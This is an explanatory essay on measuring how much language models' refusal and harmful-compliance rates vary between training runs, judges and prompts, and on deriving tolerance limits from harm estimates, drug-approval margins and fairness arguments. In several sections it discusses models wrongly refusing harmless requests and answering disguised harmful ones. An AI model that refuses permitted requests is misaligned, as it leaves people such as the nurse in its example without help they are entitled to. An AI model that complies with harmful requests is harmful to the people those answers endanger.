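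Individual refusals have poor repeatability. *The Instability of Safety* gave 876 plainly harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 responses. Across just the five responses at the highest temperature, 13% to 24% did. Even when the models always took the most probable token, 5% to 12% did.

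Some of these changes came from the judge. One model produced identical text all five times in 154 cases, and the judge still gave mixed labels in nine of them. For another model, the judge gave mixed labels in only one of 643 such cases. The random part of a judge's error therefore depends on the model under test, so a figure measured on one model may not apply to another.

The instability was concentrated in certain topics. A request counted as unstable if no label covered at least 80% of its responses. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A tester could save effort by repeating unstable requests more often than stable ones.

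Such variation affects the result for a single request much more than the average over many requests. With Llama-3.1-8B at the highest temperature, labels changed on 23.6% of requests. Suppose that only those requests vary and that each is as unpredictable as a coin toss. With one response to each of the 876 requests, the standard uncertainty of the average rate would be √(0.236 × 0.25 / 876), or 0.8 percentage points. With five responses, it would be 0.4. Repetition is most useful when individual answers matter, because a single response at that temperature matched the most common of five labels only 90.3% of the time.

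### The judge

The choice of judge can change the average. *The Instability of Safety* used a second judge to label the same 35,005 responses from two of the four models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, but one counted 5.6% of responses as full answers and the other counted 8.3%. This difference of 2.7 percentage points is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five invented runs.

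Messing separated such effects systematically. The experiment used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and 141 responses from four leading models. Three judge models rated each response repeatedly, with different wordings of the judge's instructions. Messing then estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of the average safety score:

| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
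|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Some responses are less safe than others | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| The wording changes all judges' ratings alike | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve differences between judges account for 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, this share stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for the high share.

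The usual standard error omits these sources because testers calculate it only from the variation between test items. In simplified form, the variance of an average over N items and M judges is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(judges)/M.

Adding items shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In Messing's safety test and a second test of political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A larger test can make the interval less likely to contain the target value, because the interval narrows around a value that reflects one judge's strictness. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, 95% intervals contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

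JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that omitting an important source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether an item meets its specification. Messing found a related problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer. The published intervals count only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects each model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

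More judges help up to a point. Compared with a single judge and one wording of the instructions, Messing projected that three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only another 5%. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Finding out which judge is most accurate requires comparing them with trusted labels, usually from people.

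These percentages don't apply directly to a comparison between training runs, because a judge's overall strictness cancels out when runs are compared. But a judge that is stricter with some runs than with others distorts the differences between them, and Messing's analysis doesn't measure that effect. The effect could be large, since using a second judge markedly changed the share of variance that Chang and colleagues attributed to chance in training.

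### The choice of prompts

Two kinds of noise remain once the tester has fixed the judge. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from having sampled one set of questions instead of another. Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen harmful prompt with probability p, which varies from prompt to prompt, and let p̄ be the average of p. For a single response to a single prompt,

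p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The left side is the total variance. On the right, Var(p) is the data noise, and E[p(1 − p)], the average of p(1 − p) over prompts, is the prediction noise. Sampling K responses per prompt divides only the prediction noise by K, while adding prompts reduces both. If suitable prompts are plentiful, a tester should usually add new ones rather than repeat old ones. Repeating prompts is worthwhile when good ones are scarce, as they often are for dangerous subjects that need expert authors.

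Comparing two models on the same prompts removes much of the data noise, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In Wang's example, a programming test of 164 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 6 percentage points if the tester treats the scores as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, reduces it to between 1 and 2 points. Across many tests, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. The tests covered abilities such as mathematics and programming, so a developer should check whether the same holds for refusals.

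Wang also mentions the training seed as a possible source of prediction noise. That makes sense when a tester is comparing two training recipes, but when the tester wants to know how one checkpoint behaves, the seed is already fixed and adds no noise.

Keller and colleagues estimate the components jointly, using a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical validity, difficulty varied less, but the models answered each question less consistently. The averages alone would not have shown this difference.

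The NIST study compares released models and does not cover repeated training runs, but the method can accommodate them. A developer could fit

log[ pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ] = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that run j answers prompt i. The term μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the effect of the prompt and bⱼ is the effect of the run. The last term, dᵢⱼ, captures prompts on which a particular run is unusually weak or strong. The spread of bⱼ is the between-run variation in overall level, and the spread of dᵢⱼ shows how much the runs differ in which prompts they answer. With five runs, however, the calculation estimates the spread of bⱼ from only five values.

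### A budget for the five runs

The five models in the invented example have harmful-compliance rates of 1.2%, 1.6%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 3.2%. Suppose the developer has evaluated three sources of uncertainty in each rate. Chance in the answers, including the judge's random slips, contributes 0.3 percentage points and is independent for each model. The choice of prompts contributes 0.4 points, and the judge's bias contributes 0.3 points after correction. All five models share the last two errors because they were tested with the same prompts and judge. These figures are also invented, but a test of about 780 prompts with one response to each could produce the first two. At a rate of 2%, the standard error from those two sources combined is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 780), or 0.5 points, which equals √(0.3² + 0.4²).

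The uncertainty of one checkpoint's rate is therefore √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = √0.34, or 0.58 points. With a coverage factor of 2, the last model's rate is 3.2% ± 1.2 points, or 2.0% to 4.4%. The interval extends past the 4% limit even though the measured rate is below it. The usual solution is a guard band, which moves the pass mark away from the limit.

To find the between-run variation, the developer starts with the variance of the five measured rates, which is 0.58 in squared percentage points. (That it matches the 0.58 points above is a coincidence.) Errors that all five runs share move every rate together, so they add nothing to this variance. The independent noise does add to it, and removing it leaves

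√(0.58 − 0.09) = √0.49 = 0.7 points.

Entering both the raw spread of 0.76 points and the noise of 0.3 in a budget would count the noise twice.

The next table applies the same figures to three measurands. For the recipe's average and for the next run, the estimate is the average of the five rates, 2.0%. The entries are variances in squared percentage points:

| Source | One checkpoint | Recipe's average | Next run |
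|---|---|---|---|
| Between-run variation | none | 0.49/5 = 0.10 | 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59 |
| Chance in the answers | 0.09 | 0.09/5 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Choice of prompts | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Judge bias | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Standard uncertainty (points) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The budget for one checkpoint includes no between-run variation, but in the budget for the next run it accounts for more than two thirds of the variance. It appears twice in that column because the next run will differ from the recipe's average and because the developer estimated that average from only five runs.

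The table also shows where further effort would help. Using four times as many prompts would halve the uncertainty from the answers and from the choice of prompts. The uncertainty for one checkpoint would fall from 0.58 to 0.39 points, but for the next run it would fall only from 0.93 to 0.85. Runs really differ by 0.7 points, and the developer can reduce that difference only by changing the recipe, not by testing more.

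The 0.7-point estimate is itself uncertain. If the rates follow a normal distribution, five runs are consistent with a between-run standard deviation anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 points at 95% confidence. A coverage factor of 2 is suitable only when the standard deviation is known much more precisely, so using it here would make the interval for the next run too narrow.

The usual interval also works poorly at low rates. For the best model, it is 1.2% ± 1.2 points, which extends to zero even though the rate can't be zero if the test recorded harmful answers. One remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale of the mixed model above, where rates can approach zero but never reach it. If the uncertainty at 1.2% is still 0.58 points, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.1%. Its upper end, which matters more for safety, is 0.7 points higher than that of the symmetric interval.

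The example assumes that the choice of prompts affects all runs alike, but in real data, different prompts may be hard for different runs. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the answer rates of two pretraining runs on the same data. If that figure applied here, the runs would share 0.13 of the 0.16 prompt variance (0.81 × 0.16), and the other 0.03 would be particular to each run. That 0.03 would have inflated the observed spread, and removing it would lower the between-run variation from 0.70 to √0.46, or 0.68 points.

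### Would a larger test make the variation disappear?

In this example the correction for prompts is tiny, but for some models it could account for nearly all of the observed spread. Jordan (2023) argues in *Calibrated Chaos* that this is the normal case for image classifiers, and that variation between their runs is mostly harmless. Each run gets slightly different hard images right, so some runs score higher on a limited test set by luck, but their accuracy over the whole population of similar images is almost the same. Jordan found that runs with high scores on one part of a test set did hardly any better than other runs on a different part.

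If a run's successes on different images are independent of one another, the standard deviation of its test score is

√( average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n ),

where pᵢ is the share of runs that classify image i correctly and n is the number of images. This goes to zero as the test set grows.

Jordan also argues that such variation is inevitable when the runs, taken together, are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the images that 70% of runs label as cats are cats. With two possible labels, let q be the share of runs that choose the first. A single run is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance between runs on that image is half that, q(1 − q). The standard deviation of the test score on n images is therefore √(error rate / (2n)). With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, it is 0.16 percentage points, and choosing a "better" seed can't reduce it.

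The image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues fit this explanation on ordinary photographs, where two runs disagreed on 16% of the labels. Two runs can differ in correctness only where their labels differ, so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most half that rate, or 0.08. For 50,000 photographs, Jordan's formula then gives a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.13 percentage points, which is consistent with the observed 0.1.

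The limited size of the test can't explain the variation on heavily pixelated photographs. Because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 0.25, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points for 50,000 images. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than ten times as much. The runs really differed in how well they performed on pixelated photographs, and a larger test set would still have shown the difference. Unfamiliar data don't always have this effect. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, which the limited size of the test could explain.

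The results for refusals of disguised requests look more like those for the pixelated photographs. Chang and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs, while the formula gives at most 0.9 points for their 3,212 prompts. This comparison is weaker than the one for photographs because many of the prompts reuse the same 91 templates. A run that is weak against one template will fail on many prompts at once, so its results on different prompts aren't independent. A test with new templates might therefore show a smaller spread.

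Even if it did, "harmless" would be the wrong conclusion for safety, because Jordan's argument concerns averages over a fixed population of inputs. Attackers instead look for inputs that defeat a particular model, so two runs with identical averages could still need separate defenses.

A developer can test for Jordan's effect without training more models. They split the prompts into two halves, keeping all prompts that share a template in the same half, and calculate each run's rate on each half. Each run's luck with the prompts is independent between the halves, as is the chance variation in its answers, so the covariance of the two sets of rates estimates the real between-run variance. If the covariance is close to zero, most of the observed spread was luck. The estimate will be rough with only five runs, but it requires no assumption about how much of the prompt variance the runs share.

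### Missing standards and units

Behavioral tests have no measurement standard, the agreed reference that most measurements depend on. JCGM's introduction describes measurement as a comparison with such a standard, to which a laboratory can trace its results. Two laboratories that disagree about a mass can check their scales against a calibrated weight, but if two judges find that 5.6% and 8.3% of the same responses are full answers, they have no equivalent reference to show which figure is right.

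ISO 5725 lists four possible sources for a reference value: scientific theory, certification by a national or international organization, consensus from collaborative experiments, and, if none of these is available, the average of a specified population of measurements. Theory can't supply the correct share of refusals. Consensus could, if several laboratories labeled the same large set of responses and published the result for calibrating judges. The organization behind AILuminate has instead replaced its panel of judges with a single deterministic evaluator. This improves repeatability, but a fixed evaluator can make the same mistakes every time, which in ISO's terms is good precision with poor trueness.

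A saved checkpoint could also serve as a reference object. If many laboratories measured its rate on an agreed test, a new laboratory could test it first to see how far its setup deviates from theirs. The checkpoint's weights don't change, but the software and hardware that run them will, so laboratories would still have to specify both.

A more basic problem is that the labels "refusal" and "answer" are categories without a magnitude, which metrologists call nominal properties. Bilson and colleagues, at the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory, point out that the third edition of the official vocabulary of metrology explicitly excludes nominal properties from measurement, and that the GUM has no method for evaluating their uncertainty. Metrologists are discussing a chapter on nominal properties for the fourth edition but disagree about whether "measurement" should cover them.

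Bilson and colleagues propose to report the probability of each category and to summarize the uncertainty in one number. A common choice is normalized entropy,

H = − Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of category k and K is the number of categories. It is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. In *The Instability of Safety*, for example, a model gave ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers to one request for a copyrighted passage. Its normalized entropy is 0.91, close to the maximum.

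Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's responses are, regardless of which ones are dangerous. Three refusals and ten full answers would have given the same 0.91, and a model that always answers has the same entropy as one that always refuses. The formula also treats the categories as unordered, although a partial answer lies between a refusal and a full one. Entropy could help a tester find unstable prompts, but it can't replace a harmful-compliance rate in a tolerance.

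Counting labels avoids part of the difficulty. The share of responses in a category is an ordinary number, so a tester can apply the GUM to it, as in the budget above. But the share still depends on where the tester sets the boundaries between categories. In the detailed analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, 83.1% of responses were refusals, 10.9% were partial answers and 5.9% were full answers. The harmful-compliance rate is 5.9% if only full answers count and 16.8% if partial answers count too. More prompts, judges or training runs can't settle which rate is correct, so the developer has to choose one when defining the measurand, before setting any limit.

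## Choosing how much variation to permit

If a developer bases the limit for harmful answers on the measured rates, a worse recipe can get a higher limit. In the invented example, the five rates average 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. A limit at the mean plus three standard deviations would be 4.3%, and all five runs would pass. Suppose a worse recipe produces rates three times as high, from 3.6% to 9.6%. The same rule then gives a limit of 12.9%, and all five runs pass again, although each harmful answer does as much damage as before.

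Manufacturers avoid this mistake by separating control limits from specification limits. They calculate control limits from a machine's past output and use them to detect when the machine has changed. They base specification limits on what the part has to do, since a bolt must fit its hole however much the machine varies. A developer can likewise use the spread between runs to detect problems, because a sixth run far outside the range of the first five suggests a fault in training. The spread also shows how many runs are likely to meet a limit, but the developer has to base the limit itself on the consequences of the behavior.

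### Deriving a limit from harm

The harm a model causes depends on how many harmful requests it receives, how often it answers them, how many of those answers other safeguards stop, and how much damage the rest do. As a formula,

expected harm per month = N · r · (1 − c) · s,

where N is the number of harmful requests per month, r is the harmful-compliance rate, c is the share of harmful answers that other safeguards catch, and s is the average harm from an answer that gets through. If H is the most harm per month that the developer will accept, the rate must satisfy

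r ≤ H / [ N · (1 − c) · s ].

Suppose the developer in the invented example serves 100 million conversations a month, and 0.002% of them, or 2,000, contain a harmful request. A filter that reads each answer before the user sees it catches 75% of the harmful ones. One in 20 of the harmful answers that get through leads to a serious incident, and the developer accepts an average of one such incident a month. The tolerance limit is then 1 / (2,000 × 0.25 × 0.05) = 1/25, so the model may answer at most 4% of harmful requests. At that rate it answers 80 of them, 20 answers get past the filter, and one causes an incident on average. The limit applies to a model's true rate, not its measured one.

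The limit is only as reliable as the inputs used to calculate it. The share of 0.002% is realistic for one kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, gives that figure for requests that broke the company's election rules, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations. But that is only five conversations. At 95% confidence, a count of five is consistent with a long-run average of 1.6 to 11.7 such requests per 250,000 conversations, which would put the example's limit between 1.7% and 12%. A developer with so little data should count more conversations before settling on a limit, or assume a number of requests near the top of the range.

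The limit also changes with the service. If traffic doubles, it falls to 2%, and the invented models at 2.2% and 3.2% no longer qualify, although their behavior is the same. Better safeguards raise the limit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that users interact with a whole system, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. However, the developer must measure the catch rate, c, on harmful answers that the model gave. A disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter, so a catch rate measured on ordinary harmful text would be too high.

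Severity is the hardest input to estimate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its models, lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely it is, whether the information is freely available, how severe and reversible the damage would be, how many people it would affect, and how vulnerable they are. The list is meant to guide a model's decisions about single requests, but a developer could also use it to sort test prompts into severity classes. If s is ten times as high in one class and the other inputs are equal, that class's limit is 0.4% instead of 4%. Without separate classes, a model could answer more questions about weapons and fewer about copyright while its average stayed the same.

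H is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, so it cannot be calculated. The people who bear the harm have a stronger claim to make that judgment than the company that profits from the service. They should know that H is an average. If incidents occur independently at an average of one a month, about a quarter of months will have two or more.

### Limits, ranges and margins

A limit on the rate of harmful answers is only one form of tolerance. Other behaviors need other forms, as these invented examples show:

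| Form of tolerance | Behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided limit | Answering harmful requests | At most 4% |
| Two-sided range | Refusing borderline requests | Between 15% and 30% |
| Margin relative to an approved model | Answering harmful requests after a model is replaced | At most 1.2 points above the approved model |
| Cap on case-by-case disagreement | Answering harmful requests that the approved model refused | At most 5 per 1,000 prompts |
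| Near-zero tolerance | Helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties | Any confirmed case stops the release |

A one-sided limit suits a behavior that is never desirable, such as complying with harmful requests, because a lower rate than expected is not a problem. But a model that refused every request would also meet this limit, with a harmful-compliance rate of zero, so the limit is not enough on its own.

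A two-sided range sets both a minimum and a maximum refusal rate for borderline requests. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer could help a person make a toxic gas or avoid making one by accident. They argue that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, because it can keep people from information and resources they need. The developer would set the minimum based on the harm of answering too freely and the maximum based on the harm of refusing too much. These harms differ, so the range need not be symmetric around the current model's rate. Plainly harmless requests need a separate maximum and no minimum. This limit is especially important because refusals of harmless requests varied more between Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs than answers to harmful requests did.

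Political leaning also needs a two-sided range, since a developer that aims for neutrality should object equally to a lean in either direction. Suppose the developer requires an agreement score (the share of contested survey questions on which the model sides with Democrats) between 45% and 55%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between seeds may have reached 18 points for one balanced training set. If runs follow a normal distribution centered on 50% with that standard deviation, only about one in five would qualify. That would be a reason to change the recipe, or to train several models and select among them, rather than to widen the range.

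A margin relative to an approved model protects people who have already adapted to that model. In the invented example, a hospital built a service on the 1.2% model. Suppose its staff review every harmful answer in their logs and could handle twice as many. The margin is then 1.2 percentage points, so a replacement may have a rate of up to 2.4%. The 2.2% model would be acceptable and the 3.2% model would not, although both are below the general limit of 4%. A customer with more staff could accept a larger margin.

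### How medicine sets margins

Drug regulators have long had to decide how far a product may differ from one that patients already use. To get a generic drug approved, the manufacturer usually gives volunteers the generic and the original at different times and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. Under the usual standard in the United States and Europe, the average amount from the generic must be between 80% and 125% of the amount from the original. The whole 90% confidence interval for this ratio must fall within that range, so a generic whose measured ratio is close to either end will normally fail.

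The range comes from a medical judgment that, for most drugs, a difference of about 20% in exposure has no important effect on patients. The upper end is 125% rather than 120% because regulators compare ratios. If the generic gives 80% of the original's exposure, the original gives 100/80, or 125%, of the generic's, so the choice of reference product doesn't affect the verdict.

Regulators change the range when the consequences differ. A small change in exposure to some drugs can cause serious harm, as with tacrolimus, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. For total exposure to these drugs, European regulators narrow the range to about 90% to 111%. They may also widen the range for peak concentration to as much as about 70% to 143% if the original drug varies greatly from one dose to the next in the same patient.

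The observed spread used in this last rule is variation that patients have already lived with, and the manufacturer must also justify why a larger difference would be harmless. A developer could argue in the same way from several model versions that users had relied on without trouble, but not from five runs that never left the laboratory.

Copying the range of 80% to 125% from medicine would make little sense. With the 1.2% model as the reference, it would permit rates from 0.96% to 1.5%, which would exclude the other four invented models. Yet under the assumptions used to derive the 4% limit, moving from 1.2% to 1.6% would add only 0.1 incidents a month. The lower limit would also exclude models for being too safe.

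Non-inferiority trials use a one-sided margin, which is closer to what a safety test needs. Researchers use them to show that a new treatment is not worse than a proven one by more than a set margin. They run these trials when the new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, and when giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

Medical researchers use two steps to decide how much worse a new treatment may be than a proven one. First, they cautiously estimate from earlier trials how much better the proven treatment is than a placebo, because a new treatment that lost this whole advantage might be no better than nothing. Then they decide how much of the advantage patients could reasonably give up, often no more than half. For example, if a standard drug prevents at least six deaths per 100 patients, preserving half of that effect gives a margin of three extra deaths per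 100. Doctors may insist on a smaller margin if they consider three extra deaths too many.

For a language model, safety training corresponds to the proven treatment. Suppose a model answers 60% of harmful requests before safety training and 2% afterwards. Preserving half of the 58-point improvement would permit a rate of 31%, far above the limit of 4%. When a treatment works this well, the margin has to depend on the harm from the remaining failures rather than on the share of the effect that a replacement preserves. The half rule is more useful for a small improvement. If a new training method lowered the rate from 3.5% to 2.0%, a replacement with a rate of up to 2.75% would keep at least half of the gain.

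Repeated comparisons can also let quality drift. Each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before and still be within the margin, until the latest is much worse than the original. Similarly, with a margin of 1.2 points, successive AI models could go from 1.2% to 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Each step is within the margin, but the last model exceeds the general limit. To prevent this, a developer can keep comparing new models with the first approved one and also apply the one-sided limit.

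### When the average holds but the failures move

A replacement model can answer harmful prompts at the same average rate as the approved model and still be more dangerous. Suppose each model answers 20 of 1,000 harmful test prompts (2%), but only 12 of these prompts are the same. This 60% overlap is realistic, since Chang and colleagues found an overlap of about 61% between the reliable failures of two pretraining runs on the same data.

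The developer has tuned a filter to the approved model's failures, and it catches 15 of the 20. If it catches the same proportion of the 12 shared failures but none of the eight new ones, it stops only nine of the replacement's harmful answers:

| | Approved model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered, out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Answers caught by the filter | 15 | 9 |
| Answers that get through | 5 | 11 |
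| Highest permissible rate | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The filter's catch rate has fallen from 75% to 45%. With the lower rate, the harm calculation gives a limit of 1 / (2,000 × 0.55 × 0.05), or 1.8%, so the replacement exceeds the limit even though its average is still 2%. The example is pessimistic, since a good filter would also catch some of the new failures. But it shows why a limit on the average is valid only for the model and safeguards the developer calculated it for.

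A cap on case-by-case disagreement addresses this problem. The cap could apply to the share of prompts on which the two models differ, the quantity behind ambiguity and discrepancy, but this share is always small when failures are rare. Two models that each answer at most 4% of harmful prompts can't disagree on more than 8% of them, so a cap of 10% would never exclude a model. This measure also counts improvements as disagreements, so a replacement that reduced failures from 20 to five would add at least 15 disagreements to the count.

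A better cap counts only changes for the worse. In the example, the replacement answers eight harmful prompts that the approved model refused, so a cap of five would exclude it. The developer could set the cap at the number of new failures its staff can examine and cover with the filter before release. Customers may want a similar cap on new refusals of harmless requests, since these can break a product that depends on a particular kind of prompt. For both caps, the tester should give each model every prompt several times to avoid counting chance differences between single responses.

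### What behavior documents settle

Developers have already published many of the judgments needed to set tolerances. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), assigned every instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models could override the rules at the highest level, called root. Most of these rules were prohibitions, for example on behavior that could contribute to a catastrophe or cause direct physical harm.

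OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organized around five values, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with the old and found that OpenAI's red-line principles, its commitments about how its models may be used, had not changed. The levels of authority were also fundamentally the same. But in explaining the purpose of root rules, the new text puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

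The rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions also moved from the root level to one that users can override. A developer who derived a near-zero tolerance from the old text would need to reconsider it. Developers should therefore record which version of a document each tolerance comes from.

The documents distinguish several classes of behavior, and each suggests a different form of tolerance. The classes below come from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the last column is an inference from them:

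| Class of behavior | Example | Suitable tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm boundary | Serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties | Near zero |
| Default that only an explicit instruction can change | Objectivity on political questions | Narrow two-sided range |
| Matter of judgment | Questions about dangerous household chemicals | Wider two-sided range |
| Default that context can change | Tone and length | Usually none for safety |

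Askell and Carlsmith write that firm rules make the most sense when errors are so severe that predictability is critical, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Their constitution contains seven such rules, called hard constraints, which cover areas such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on power grids and water systems, and sexual material involving children. They accept that a model may sometimes act wrongly by following a hard constraint, because they value its reliability more. By that reasoning, any variation between runs on a hard constraint is a failure. If four runs always refuse to help with a biological weapon and the fifth sometimes helps, the recipe has not produced the reliability that justified the rule.

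The hard constraints apply only to flagrant cases, where the model knows it would be crossing the line or thinks it quite likely. Askell and Carlsmith leave unclear cases to judgment. A test with a near-zero tolerance for variation should therefore use only flagrant requests. Adding ordinary chemistry questions would penalize a model for using the judgment the constitution calls for.

A near-zero tolerance can't require a test to prove that the failure rate is exactly zero. If a harm is 10,000 times as severe as in the invented example, the formula gives a limit of 0.0004%, but 3,000 prompts without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.1%. A practical rule is to stop the release after any confirmed violation. The developer must then rely on safeguards outside the model for failures too rare for the test to find.

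Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgment to rules for most behavior, but acknowledge that this makes models less predictable and harder to evaluate. Two runs could both use reasonable judgment and give different answers to the same borderline request, so behaviors left to judgment need wider tolerances. If that variation is unacceptable to a developer, a more specific rule may reduce it. OpenAI gives reduced variation across similar prompts as one reason to write detailed guidance, and Anthropic likewise says that bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable and testable. But a model may apply a detailed rule rigidly in a situation the developer did not foresee.

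Some variation may arise because the model specs are unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* tested this with more than 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two values. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poorer communities less, which sets social equity against business success. The team gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favored a value that others opposed.

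The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Requests that produced high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five to break at least one of its principles. Many of these requests exposed a conflict in the text. For example, the principle of assuming good intentions can clash with a safety restriction when someone asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses. If no response can satisfy both principles, a tighter tolerance won't help, and the developer has to fix the document first. The models agreed more where the boundary was clear. All 12 models refused more often than usual when a request involved a risk of child grooming.

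The study compares models from different developers and releases, not training runs that differ only in random seed, so its figures can't set a tolerance for runs of one recipe. The team also notes that training data and methods could explain some of the differences, and that it relied mainly on Claude models as judges. The requests are public, so a developer could still give them to models from several runs of one recipe. The written rules would be worth checking wherever those models disagree strongly.

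### Whether arbitrary differences wrong anyone

The harm calculation counts incidents, but a person can also object to being treated differently because of a random seed. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a drug overdose, and a model trained the same way from a different seed would have answered it. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas raised this problem in 2022 for models that make decisions about people. They asked how a developer can justify an unfavorable decision if an equally accurate model would have decided in the person's favor.

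A developer with many equally accurate models can choose among them based on fairness. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that organizations that use algorithms for housing, employment and credit should have to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one with unequal effects. By the same reasoning, if one of five acceptable language models refuses more harmless questions about a particular religion than the others do, its developer has little excuse for deploying that one. The developer still needs to check the chosen model in use, because a model that discriminates less in one population may discriminate more in another, as *Allocation Multiplicity* notes.

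*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the randomness of training with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. Cooper measures the problem by self-consistency, which is high for a person if models trained by the same process usually make the same decision about them. Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and making no prediction for people on whom the models disagree too much. This remedy is harder to apply to a chatbot because refusing is already one of the two outcomes in dispute, so a chatbot that declined whenever its runs disagreed would refuse more often. A clarifying question or a referral to a person would be closer to neutral.

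Arbitrary decisions can also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) describes the choice among equally good moderation models as a lottery that decides which texts are treated arbitrarily. The lottery was unfair because a text's chance of arbitrary treatment depended on which group of people it targeted. A cap on disagreement should therefore apply within each group as well as overall.

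In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances, above all when the same arbitrary judgment shuts a person out of opportunities across a whole sector. An applicant rejected because of one employer's odd preference can try others, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, the applicant fails everywhere for the same reason. *Allocation Multiplicity*, which Creel co-wrote, adopts their definition of an arbitrary model as one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition, a model that performs as well as any other can't be arbitrary, although using it everywhere may still be unfair. Creel and Hellman suggest that decision-makers choose at random among equally good models, which would increase variation between decision-makers.

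Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm throughout a field. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier work on its dangers. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately, yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because everyone using it makes the same mistakes. Systems built on the same pretrained model may also tend to exclude the same people. But Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture increases the risk that someone is excluded everywhere. They conclude that the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive against monoculture in general.

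For language models, much depends on whether the person who tries several services has a legitimate request. Suppose there are five services. Each wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests and wrongly answers 2% of harmful ones:

| | Five identical models | Five models with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that every service refuses | 10% | 0.001% |
| Harmful requests that at least one service answers | 2% | 9.6% |

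Both columns have the same average number of mistakes per service. Variety makes it almost certain that the nurse can get an answer from at least one service, but it also makes a malicious user almost five times as likely to succeed.

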